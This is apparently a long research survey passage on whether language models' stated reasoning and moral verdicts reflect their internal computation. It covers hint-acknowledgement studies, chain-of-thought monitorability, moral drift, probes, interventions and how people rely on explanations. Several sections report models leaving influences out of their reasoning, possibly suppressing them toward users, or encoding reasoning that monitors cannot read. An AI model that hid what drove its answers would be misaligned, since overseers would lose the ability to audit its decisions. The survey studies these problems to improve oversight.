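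Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length before answering. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two of these models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out these hints were longer than those that mentioned them, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, the model still mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

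Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied by kind of hint. The rate was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which suggest an answer that someone else favours, like the reviewer's note in the clinic.

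These percentages depend on the classification method. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on sycophancy hints two of the classifiers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. It would therefore be risky to compare Young's figures with those of Chen and colleagues and conclude that models' stated reasons have become more faithful.

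A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it to the user. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked about influences. Either way, a nurse at the clinic who sees only the reply will miss much of what an auditor could find in the chain. The gap also fits Samway and colleagues' finding that chains of thought tracked models' choices better than post-hoc explanations did.

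How often a model acknowledges one kind of influence may not predict how often it acknowledges another. According to Young, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring if it contains the information an overseer needs. Researchers call this property monitorability. A chain can be entirely accurate and still be hard to monitor because the model has left out the factor that matters. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the monitorability of its models' reasoning had declined.

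### A moral argument in four steps

The hint studies used factual questions with one correct answer. Hints are harder to tell from reasons in moral cases, because a previous reviewer's decision might deserve some weight. Huang and colleagues used moral scenarios, but they mainly studied how a written argument develops, and only indirectly whether it produces the verdict. They gave GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B 1,200 scenarios, 400 each from Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101. The prompt required four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and integrate the analysis into a judgement.

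Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. The theory with the most points counts as dominant, and the drift rate is the share of moves between steps at which the dominant theory changes:

drift = [1 / (*n* − 1)] × Σ 1[*f*(*t*) ≠ *f*(*t* + 1)]

Here *n* is the number of steps and *f*(*t*) is the dominant theory at step *t*. The term 1[…] is 1 if two neighbouring steps have different dominant theories and 0 if they have the same one. An invented argument from the clinic's assistant might receive these scores:

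| Step | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Contractualism | Contractarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "A duty of secrecy conflicts with a duty to protect life." | **40** | 25 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 2. "He confided in me, and I should be worthy of that." | 25 | 15 | **35** | 20 | 5 |
| 3. "Silence could cost his life. An alert could cost his trust." | 15 | **45** | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 4. "His death would be far worse, so I will alert the staff." | 25 | **40** | 15 | 15 | 5 |

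The dominant theory changes at two of the three moves, so the drift rate is 0.67.

In the real data, the average drift rate ranged from 55.4% to 57.7% across the three models, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of arguments kept the same dominant theory throughout. All three models turned to utilitarianism at the third step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that asking for "multiple perspectives" may prompt a comparison of costs and benefits. If so, some of the drift comes from the form the models had to fill in and would appear in almost any case.

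A separate experiment tested whether switching theories is a fault. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios, either in structured steps or in free-form text. They either chose theories freely or had to use a single required one. The table shows the average share of verdicts that matched the datasets' labels.

| | Free choice of theories | One required theory |
|---|---|---|
| Structured steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
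| Free-form text | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Only structured steps with a free choice of theories did clearly better, and Huang and colleagues conclude that combining theories helps when the reasoning is organised. The lower scores do not necessarily mean worse reasoning, because a model can apply a required theory correctly and still disagree with the label. The experiment also bears on the dispute over stated reasons, since changing how the models had to reason changed their verdicts. But the instruction might have affected the verdicts directly, without the written steps having any effect. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the instruction and edit the steps.

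### Probes and steering on the written steps

Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the scorer's division of points from the activations of the two open models. They measured errors with the KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction:

KL = Σ *y*(*k*) × log[*y*(*k*) / *ŷ*(*k*)]

The sum runs over the five theories. *y*(*k*) is the share of points the scorer gave theory *k*, and *ŷ*(*k*) is the probe's prediction of that share. The best probe for Llama was at layer 63 of 81, with an average divergence of 0.123. For Qwen it was at layer 17 of 81, with 0.137. Always predicting the average division of points for that step, without using activations, gave 0.159 for Llama and 0.165 for Qwen. The probes therefore found some information about the theories, but their divergence was only about a fifth lower than this baseline.

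The timing of the readings is a bigger problem for using them as evidence of faithfulness. The probes read the activation at the last token of a step, after the model had written it, and the labels described the same text. If a model had just written "his death would be far worse", its activations would carry traces of that sentence whether or not that consideration influenced its verdict. A reading taken before the step, or before the first step, would be more informative.

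The steering results are even weaker. Without steering, both models matched the labels slightly more often when their arguments kept to one theory than when they drifted, by 2.8 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. Huang and colleagues then added a direction associated with consistent utilitarian arguments while the models wrote. Qwen's gap widened to 4.0 points, and Llama's fell to −0.2. With roughly 200 consistent and 300 drifting arguments per model, each gap has a typical error of about 4.5 points, so the opposite effects could easily be due to chance. The steered models also ran at a lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering.

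### How much depends on the scorer

The drift rates, the probes' labels and the groups in the steering experiment all come from GPT-OSS-120B's scores. The dominant theory typically received only 35 of the 100 points, and an even split would give each theory 20. A small change in scoring could therefore create or remove a switch. In one argument that Huang and colleagues present as stable, deontology and utilitarianism tie at three of the four steps. In another, which they label unstable, utilitarianism is dominant at one step with 34 points, against 33 each for deontology and virtue ethics.

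Three trained annotators scored a sample of steps, and the average cosine similarity between their scores and the model's was 0.859. Cosine similarity is a lenient measure here, so this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. An annotator who gave every theory 20 points without reading the text would have a similarity of 0.92 with a scorer who gave 35, 20, 20, 15 and 10.

The human annotators and the scorer disagreed almost completely on whether switches were justified. The annotators called them justified in 94.4% of 90 judgements. The scorer gave the arguments an average of about 0.19 out of 1, but nearly all of that came from arguments without a switch, which automatically received 1. Arguments with a switch must have averaged about 0.01 to 0.03. The annotators also rated consistent and drifting arguments equally coherent on average, at about 81 out of 100.

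Huang and colleagues found a link between models' written arguments and their later behaviour. They chose 20 consistent and 20 drifting arguments and challenged each judgement in three ways. The models reported changing their judgement in 88.3% of challenges to drifting arguments and 68.3% of challenges to consistent ones. The statistical test treats the 120 challenges as independent, although they come from only 40 arguments, and hard cases might produce both drifting arguments and changeable verdicts. Still, a clinic could run this check on its own assistant without access to activations.

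### High-minded reasons for ordinary choices

A written argument can also conflict with the choice that follows it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such conflicts in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Language models acting as judges sorted the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Reasons at stages 1 and 2 concern punishment and self-interest, those at 3 and 4 social expectations and rules, and those at 5 and 6 abstract principles such as universal rights. The judges placed 86% of the responses at stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20% for people.

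Most models' reasons broadly matched their choices, but some models gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that Kasat and colleagues consider more typical of stages 3 and 4, a pattern they call moral decoupling. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning.

Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons rather than their choices, and two people at the same stage can choose differently. But in one chart, Kasat and colleagues count breaking a rule as the principled choice. By that standard, an assistant that kept the patient's secret out of respect for his autonomy would have a high-stage reason for a low-stage act, even though the reason supports the act. The researchers also did not check the judges' classifications against human ones. Their figures conflict too. The main table puts 10% of responses at stage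 4, but according to an appendix, only two models gave such responses, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% overall.

Even a real inconsistency between stated reasons and a choice does not always mean the reasoning is unfaithful. Suppose the assistant writes that life matters more than secrecy and then keeps the secret. If the choice depended on something it left out, such as an instruction not to disturb staff at night, its stated reasoning is misleading. But it may instead have reasoned badly, and the written reasoning may record that accurately. Comparing reasons with choices would also miss unfaithful reasoning that happens to agree with the choice.

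Kasat and colleagues also found that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, and they argue that a system that gives the same output for different problems is not reasoning about them. But in their results, almost all the models broke a rule in the trolley problem and followed one in the dilemma about a doctor telling the truth, so the choices did depend on the case. They also make the broader claim that training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the substance, but they describe this as a correlational inference that would need evidence from inside the models.

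### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring argue that hint tests examine the kind of influence that is hardest to detect. A model can follow a hint to pick option C without working anything out, so the hint need not appear in its written reasoning. If a problem takes more steps than the model can complete internally, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them. Faking those results is difficult, because wrong ones would lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise links a chain's causal role to the task's difficulty.

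Suppose the patient's record shows that he has collected four packs of 30 tablets and taken 40. The assistant may need to write down that he has 80 left before it can recognise the danger. An auditor could change "80" to "8" in the chain and check whether the assistant still alerts the staff. If it doesn't, the alert depended on that step.

This is a good argument for trusting the steps that a model needs, but it applies less well to the original clinic case, because "I am going to harm myself" requires no calculation and the assistant could choose between "alert" and "keep" before writing anything. Even when a step is necessary, other factors can influence the decision. The assistant could count the tablets correctly and still base its decision partly on the clinic's fear of a lawsuit. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text in ways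 a human reader would not recognise.

Fewer problems may also require written reasoning as models improve. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) could read 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5 when it completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, so the model had carried out all three steps without writing them out.

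### Concepts that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues' method can test more directly whether stated reasons and verdicts have a common source. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language introduction to the research, starts with the observation that people can describe a deliberate plan but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture. The researchers looked for a similar distinction in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

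Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer *l*, they compute

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

where *h*(*l*, *t*) is the residual stream at layer *l* and token *t*. The derivative measures how a small change there would alter the last layer at the same token or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes most of what is peculiar to any single text. Multiplying an activation by *J*(*l*) and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary, and so a direction for each word. At any moment only a few of these directions are strongly active, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

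The researchers then swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model normally answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 questions that depended on an unstated intermediate concept, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Similar swaps changed what a model reported when the researchers asked it to think of something and name it. The same representations can therefore support both reasoning and report, which is evidence against the view that a model's account of itself is always separate from its computation.

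Other tasks support the critics. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had found the word "Spanish" equally often in all these tasks, so its presence did not show that the model was using it. Evidently, the representation that determines what a model reports does not always determine what it does.

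In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. In those cases, the lens now detected words such as "ethical" and "honest", and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. This shows that training can connect what a model would say with what it does, but not how strong that connection is in a model without such training.

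Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, apply a related technique to every token of a chain of thought. They track how concepts emerge, pass between layers and reach the text, then train a classifier on these patterns to detect unfaithful reasoning. Training requires chains already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so any errors in the test used to label them can carry over to the classifier's judgements.

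Suppose the clinic's assistant explains that it alerted the staff because the patient was in danger. An auditor with access to the weights could swap the model's internal direction for "danger" with the one for "safety" throughout the message, then ask for a new verdict and explanation. If both changed, the verdict and the stated reason would depend on the same representation. If the explanation changed but the assistant still alerted the staff, the verdict would not depend on the representation behind the explanation. The test would be harder for reasons such as "a duty to warn" or "breach of confidence", because the basic lens has directions only for single tokens and many moral reasons take several words to express.

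## Whether moral judgement has a location, and what an intervention proves

If swapping "danger" for "safety" inside the clinic's assistant changed its verdict, the auditor might report having found the place where the assistant makes moral judgements. That report would combine three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **The information is readable there.** A probe can tell from the activations at that place whether the patient is in danger.
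- **Changing the place changes the verdict.** An intervention there makes the assistant keep the secret instead of alerting the staff.
- **The assistant ordinarily uses the place.** When it processes a real message and nobody intervenes, its verdict depends on what that place represents.

An audit needs to establish the claim about ordinary use, because only that claim explains the verdict a real patient received. Studies usually test one or both of the other two claims and then infer this one.

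### How an intervention can succeed through an unused pathway

The inference can fail even when the tests go perfectly. Consider an invented assistant whose activation has three numbers. The first is 1 if the patient is in danger and 0 if he is not, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every real message. The third is 1 if the message contains the phrase "harm myself". The later layers compute

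score = 6 × second number + 4 × third number − 2

and the assistant alerts the staff if the score is above zero.

| Message | Activation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am going to harm myself tonight" | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | alert |
| "I am going to calm myself tonight" | (0, 0, 0) | −2 | keep |
| "I am going to take all my pills tonight" | (1, 0, 0) | −2 | keep |
| "Calm" message after the swap | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | alert |
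| "Harm" message after the opposite swap | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | −1 | keep |

The auditor tests the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two numbers equally. It works perfectly as a probe, because every dangerous message scores 0.71 along it and every harmless one scores 0. When the auditor replaces the "calm" message's component along this direction with the one from the "harm" message, the assistant alerts the staff. The opposite swap makes the assistant keep the secret.

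The direction therefore passes a reading test and intervention tests both ways, yet this assistant never uses information about danger. It says nothing about the pills because the message lacks the phrase. The swaps worked only because they moved the second number to values that no real message produces.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues constructed a case in which an intervention succeeded through a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are in practice.

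### Evidence for a few influential neurons

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, make a strong claim for localisation. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally…" and "Lying to save face is morally…". For each pair, they calculated the difference between the MLP outputs at the last token, then added a small multiple of it while the model processed one of the sentences. They measured the logit of permissive words such as "acceptable" minus the logit of restrictive words such as "wrong".

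To see how much this measure shifts without moral content, they applied the same method to neutral prompts such as "The capital of France is…". They set the threshold at 0.078, and 95% of the neutral shifts were below it. When they steered ten layers spread from the first to the last, the shift exceeded the threshold in the expected direction for 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1%). Steering did not change the model's short replies to neutral prompts in any of the 852 comparisons.

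Neutral controls are a good idea, but these show less than they seem to. The threshold comes from steering strengths of up to 1.0, while the 20.1% was measured at 1.2, the largest strength tested. At 1.0, only 3.5% of the moral pairs exceeded the threshold, a smaller share than the roughly 5% of neutral shifts, counted in both directions, that exceed it by definition. The identical replies are also unsurprising, because a shift of 0.078 changes the odds between two words by only about 8%.

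The evidence for late layers comes from a separate test in layers 28 and 31, near the end of the network. Liga and Yu selected the neurons that differed most between the two sentences and nudged only those. Nudging one neuron per layer "flipped" 89.1% of the pairs, and nudging five per layer flipped all of them. Reversing the nudge reversed the effect in 88.7% of the pairs with one neuron per layer and in 100% with five.

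A flip seems to mean a shift of more than 0.039 rather than a new verdict, since the model already preferred permissive words in 253 of the 284 pairs. A shift of that size would raise a preference of 50% to 51%. The reversal test is also easy to pass, because reversing almost any small nudge roughly reverses its effect, and Liga and Yu had already chosen each nudge's sign by checking which one raised the permissive score. Neurons unrelated to morality might do as well. Liga and Yu leave tests of random directions and other layers to future work, and acknowledge that they chose the best nudge strength using the same pairs on which they report results. Their results show that a few late-layer neurons can shift the score, but not that the model's moral stance depends on those neurons more than on others.

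### Evidence for influential attention heads

Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, looked for the source of a bias in six models. They used 50 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must spare either a group of criminals or another group, such as two women. They tracked the preference through each model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream after every layer. They also ablated individual attention heads that focused on the word "criminal" by removing their output, though they call this activation patching.

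| Model | Probability of the criminal option | First layer favouring it | Layer of the most influential head | Change after removing that head (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 4B | 100% | 0 | 12 | +0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.3% | 27 | 20 | +1.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.4% | 10 | 20 | +1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 8 | 8 | +0.23 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 95.7% | 13 | 6 | +0.38 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 58.6% | 4 | 30 | +1.35 |

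The last two models learned to imitate the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They gave both options low raw probabilities, so their figures in the second column are shares of the two options' combined probability. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that this training, called distillation, brings back a bias against criminals that the ordinary 7- and 8-billion-parameter models suppress.

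Depending on the model, the preference first appears anywhere from layer 0 to layer 27, and the most influential head is anywhere from layer 6 to layer 30. Removing that head never changed the probability by more than 1.8 percentage points. The changes were positive, which by the paper's definition means that removing a supposedly "bias-driving" head made the criminal option more likely.

It is also unclear whether the models were biased against criminals. The example prompt asks whom the car should save, so choosing the criminals would spare them. The criminals were always option 0, and the researchers do not report swapping the order. A model that preferred the answer "0" would produce the same result. Qwen 2.5 4B favoured that option from layer 0, where it had barely begun to process the dilemma.

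Other studies point to other layers. Raimondi and colleagues removed the Knobe effect by patching middle layers, while Huang and colleagues' probes worked best at very different layers in two models. These studies measured different things in different models, so together they do not show where moral judgement is located.

### Moral information in every expert

A mixture-of-experts model seems a good place to look for a moral module, because its designers have already divided it into parts. Each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each. In each layer, the router picks eight experts per token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs.

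In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe on each of the 1,024 experts to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones. All but four probes were more than 75% accurate. In the best layer, accuracy averaged 93.0% and was at least 84.4% for every expert. The pattern was already present at the earliest of 11 training checkpoints, and the five most accurate experts changed almost at random from one checkpoint to the next.

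Experts need not correspond to subjects that people recognise. The router chooses experts for each token, not for a whole message. OLMoE's training also penalises uneven use of experts, which discourages reserving one for ethics, since it would be idle on most text. Training rewards a division by subject only if it helps to predict the next token. Reblitz-Richardson cites earlier work in which experts partly specialised by type of token, so "harm" in the patient's message might go to experts that handle verbs. Specialisation by subject is still possible, since other work has found experts that specialise in computer code or particular languages.

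The probes, however, tested only whether the information was readable. Reblitz-Richardson bypassed the router and gave all 64 experts in a layer the same input, averaged over the sentence. That input already contained moral information, so an expert could pass it on without having any particular role in moral judgement. Experts with random weights would have been a useful comparison.

The evidence about the router is also less clear than the paper suggests. The largest difference in an expert's average routing probability between moral and neutral sentences was 1.8%, which Reblitz-Richardson calls negligible. But with 64 experts, the average probability is only about 1.6%. If the 1.8% is in percentage points, as its definition implies, one expert's probability changed by more than the average expert's probability. In one layer, 19 experts differed by at least half a percentage point.

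Reblitz-Richardson attributes the OLMoE probes' greater sensitivity to noise to the small outputs of the expert blocks, which were on average 74 times smaller than those of the MLP blocks in a comparable model without experts. Output size reflects how strongly the information is written, but does not show whether later layers use it.

An earlier experiment from the same project illustrates that a direction a probe can read may have little effect on a model's behaviour. The probe used one direction to detect the model's persona. Training suppressed that direction by about three standard deviations, but ratings of the model's behaviour changed by no more than 0.01 on a ten-point scale. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model also encoded the persona along other directions.

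### Activations outside their normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that, across a wide range of methods, interventions often produce activations that no real message would. This divergence is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use, like the second number in the invented assistant.

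In tests by Liu and Chen, measuring how far an altered activation was from normal ones did not reliably identify misleading interventions. *reward-lens* (2026), a programming library for examining reward models, uses this approach to flag activations beyond a set distance. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on ordinary prompts, so the researchers knew exactly which interventions had succeeded through them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying those interventions, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. The misleading interventions often produced activations closer to normal than the genuine ones did. The measure that *reward-lens* uses gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

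Liu and Chen instead propose a downstream check, which repeats the intervention while keeping each later neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on abnormal activity. In the invented assistant, this check would return the second number's contribution to zero, so the score after the swap would fall from 1 to −2 and the alert would disappear. The test had an AUC of 0.82 or higher when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

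Ablation has a related problem, because zero may itself be an abnormal value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Removing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city. Similarly, an attention head might matter to a moral verdict only because it helps the model answer in the required format. The remedy is to replace the head's output with its output on a comparable message, rather than with zero.

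Studies of moral judgement have mostly taken simpler precautions. Liga and Yu, and separately Yu and colleagues, scaled their interventions to the normal size of the activations, which limits general damage but cannot rule out a hidden pathway. Neither study reports a downstream test like the one Liu and Chen proposed in September 2026.

### Backup components

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how later parts of a language model compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across model sizes and families, although it was usually incomplete.

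If an attention head in the clinic's assistant directly adds 2.0 to the score for "alert", removing the head might lower the score by only 0.5 because later heads make up the other 1.5. An auditor who looked only at the final score would underestimate the head's role in the normal computation. The auditor can avoid this by also measuring the head's direct contribution and removing likely backups along with it.

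The small effects that Aggarwal and colleagues found could mean that the heads contribute little, or that other heads took over. The researchers removed heads one at a time and did not report how much the others compensated, so their results fit either explanation.

### Several circuits for one verdict

Even a real cause may not be the only explanation that fits the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

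Yavuz found something similar in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions required two steps, such as identifying the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) and then naming that character's enemy (Scar). Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from the first step alone usually made the model favour "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of those neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. These counts are based on the scores for the first word of each answer, and Yavuz did not generate full replies to check the separate subsets.

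*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits can also depend on which of several equally defensible analyses a researcher chooses. Two auditors could therefore give the clinic different lists of neurons "responsible" for an alert, each supported by successful interventions. If the clinic edited only the neurons on one list, those on the other might still produce the same verdict.

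The remedy is to test subsets and alternative groups of neurons, and to decide how to analyse the results before seeing them. Liga and Yu varied the number of neurons but did not look for separate groups with the same effect. In their later work with Magnini, they fixed the interpretation in advance. This limits the auditor's freedom to choose an interpretation afterwards, but it does not show that the circuit is the only one with that effect.

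### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction is a more ambitious approach. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, such as "if the patient is in danger, alert the staff", and looks for a mapping between its variables and the model's activations. They then change the activations that correspond to one variable and check whether the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted mapping can match any algorithm to any neural network perfectly. The mapping can be so complicated that it performs the algorithm's computation itself. In experiments, such mappings achieved nearly perfect scores even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The mappings also worked on new data, so testing on new data did not expose the problem.

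The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, or to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings can also link causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable the researcher expected to find. *Perturbation* (2026) notes that a linear search can find spurious structure even in untrained models. Researchers should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the model to see how well it does there.

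This objection applies less to the moral studies discussed here, because they mostly use differences of means and simple probes instead of searching for a mapping that produces the desired effect. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison with an untrained model tested the reading method, not an intervention.

### Separating moral content from moral words

Dasdan and colleagues propose a "vocabulary trap" hypothesis, which requires many of these precautions to test. In such a trap, incidental wording activates features associated with the words, and this changes the verdict or the reasons that matter to it, even though the morally relevant content is the same. In the Llama model they studied, for example, "tied up" in a dilemma coincided with features about physical restraint, and "dilemma" with features about games. To establish a trap, they call for evidence that the pattern recurs across matched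 paraphrases, that the wording changes the output, and that interventions on the features account for that change.

An experiment for the clinic could vary danger and moral vocabulary separately. Half the messages would say that the patient has saved up his tablets and will take them all tonight, and half that he has returned them to the pharmacy. Each would also mention that he has just finished an essay on either history or ethics. The essay's subject has no bearing on whether to alert anyone. The auditor would need many such sets, with different topics and ways of expressing danger, so that the word "tablets" could not explain the results. Independent raters would check that the versions differ only as intended.

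With repeated runs, the probability of an alert might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | History essay | Ethics essay |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets saved up | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Tablets returned | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Danger clearly matters to this assistant, but when there is no danger, the word "ethics" raises the probability of an alert by 0.25. To find out why, the auditor would use half of the message sets to find one direction for danger and another for moral vocabulary. They would fix the layers and strengths, then intervene on the other half:

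1. **Swap the danger component.** The auditor replaces this component in a dangerous message with the one from a harmless message about the same essay. If the probability of an alert falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the component accounts for 0.60 of the 0.80 difference.
2. **Swap the vocabulary component.** In a harmless message about an ethics essay, the auditor inserts the component from the history version. If the probability falls from 0.35 to 0.15, the component accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25 difference, which is evidence of a vocabulary trap.
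3. **Run the controls.** Components from messages with the same danger and the same essay should leave the verdict unchanged, as should random changes of the same size. The assistant should still answer unrelated questions about the message correctly.
4. **Check the pathway.** The auditor repeats the successful swaps while keeping later neurons within their normal ranges, then looks for backups and for separate groups of neurons with the same effect.

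These results would suggest that the assistant has a mechanism that responds to danger, but that certain words can also mislead the assistant. To tell whether the assistant weighs consequences or follows a fixed rule when it responds to danger, the auditor would still need messages in which an alert would probably backfire.

The verdict might also vary with the danger under every wording, even though none of the swaps changes it. Then the auditor has probably chosen the wrong components, or the assistant spreads the information too widely for a single swap to matter. Dasdan and colleagues allow for this in a criterion they call mechanistic alignment, which requires the features that carry morally relevant information to cause the verdict regardless of surface wording. Those features can be anywhere in the network and need no ethical label.

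## Whether people without technical training can use the explanations

After all these checks, an auditor might report that one component accounts for three quarters of the assistant's response to danger. Nobody at the clinic could do much with that sentence. The patient wants to know why the assistant broke his confidence, and the nurse on duty has a few minutes to decide whether to act on its alert. Both are non-expert stakeholders, people who use, oversee or live with a system's decisions and have no training in machine learning. So are most members of an ethics board, and perhaps the official who inspects the clinic. Each has a different decision to make:

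| Person | Decision | What an explanation has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whether to contest the alert | The facts about him on which it depended, so that he can correct them |
| Nurse | Whether to act on this verdict | Signs that this particular verdict may be wrong, in time to use them |
| Ethics board | Which rules the assistant should follow | How it behaves across many kinds of case, especially where duties conflict |
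| Regulator | Whether the clinic complies with the law | Records and tests that someone independent can repeat |

An explanation that helps one of these people can be useless to another. A patient who is told "The alert depended on your mention of tablets" can reply that he took them back to the pharmacy weeks ago. The same explanation is of little use to the ethics board, because its rules also have to cover patients who mention no tablets. Rates would help the board more, such as how often the assistant alerts the staff when the danger is doubtful and the patient has asked for secrecy. A regulator can hire experts, so it depends less on plain language.

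All four depend on the explanation being faithful. If the assistant says it alerted the staff because the patient was in danger, but it was actually reacting to the phrase "harm myself", the patient can prove that he was never in danger. The assistant will still alert the staff the next time he uses the phrase.

### Why satisfaction and trust are poor measures

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking readers how clear, satisfying or trustworthy they find them. Satisfaction ratings mostly measure plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility and faithfulness from utility, which is whether an explanation helps the reader achieve a goal.

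Another problem with trust ratings is that more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, a willingness to rely on a system, from reliance, which is what people actually do. Overreliance means accepting the system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to it that a person should make.

Appropriate reliance means accepting right verdicts and rejecting wrong ones. These two rates must be measured separately, because overall accuracy can stay the same while both change. Suppose the nurse reviews 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 70 of the right verdicts and 8 of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 78 of the right verdicts and 16 of the wrong ones. She makes 82 correct decisions in both cases, but with explanations she accepts twice as many wrong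 verdicts.

### How many wrong answers people accept

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both rates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight problems, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement, which gave them a reason to read carefully.

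The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace (its chain of thought), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it.

For each condition, Palod and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that participants accepted. Since there were as many wrong answers as right ones, these two figures determine how many wrong answers people accepted:

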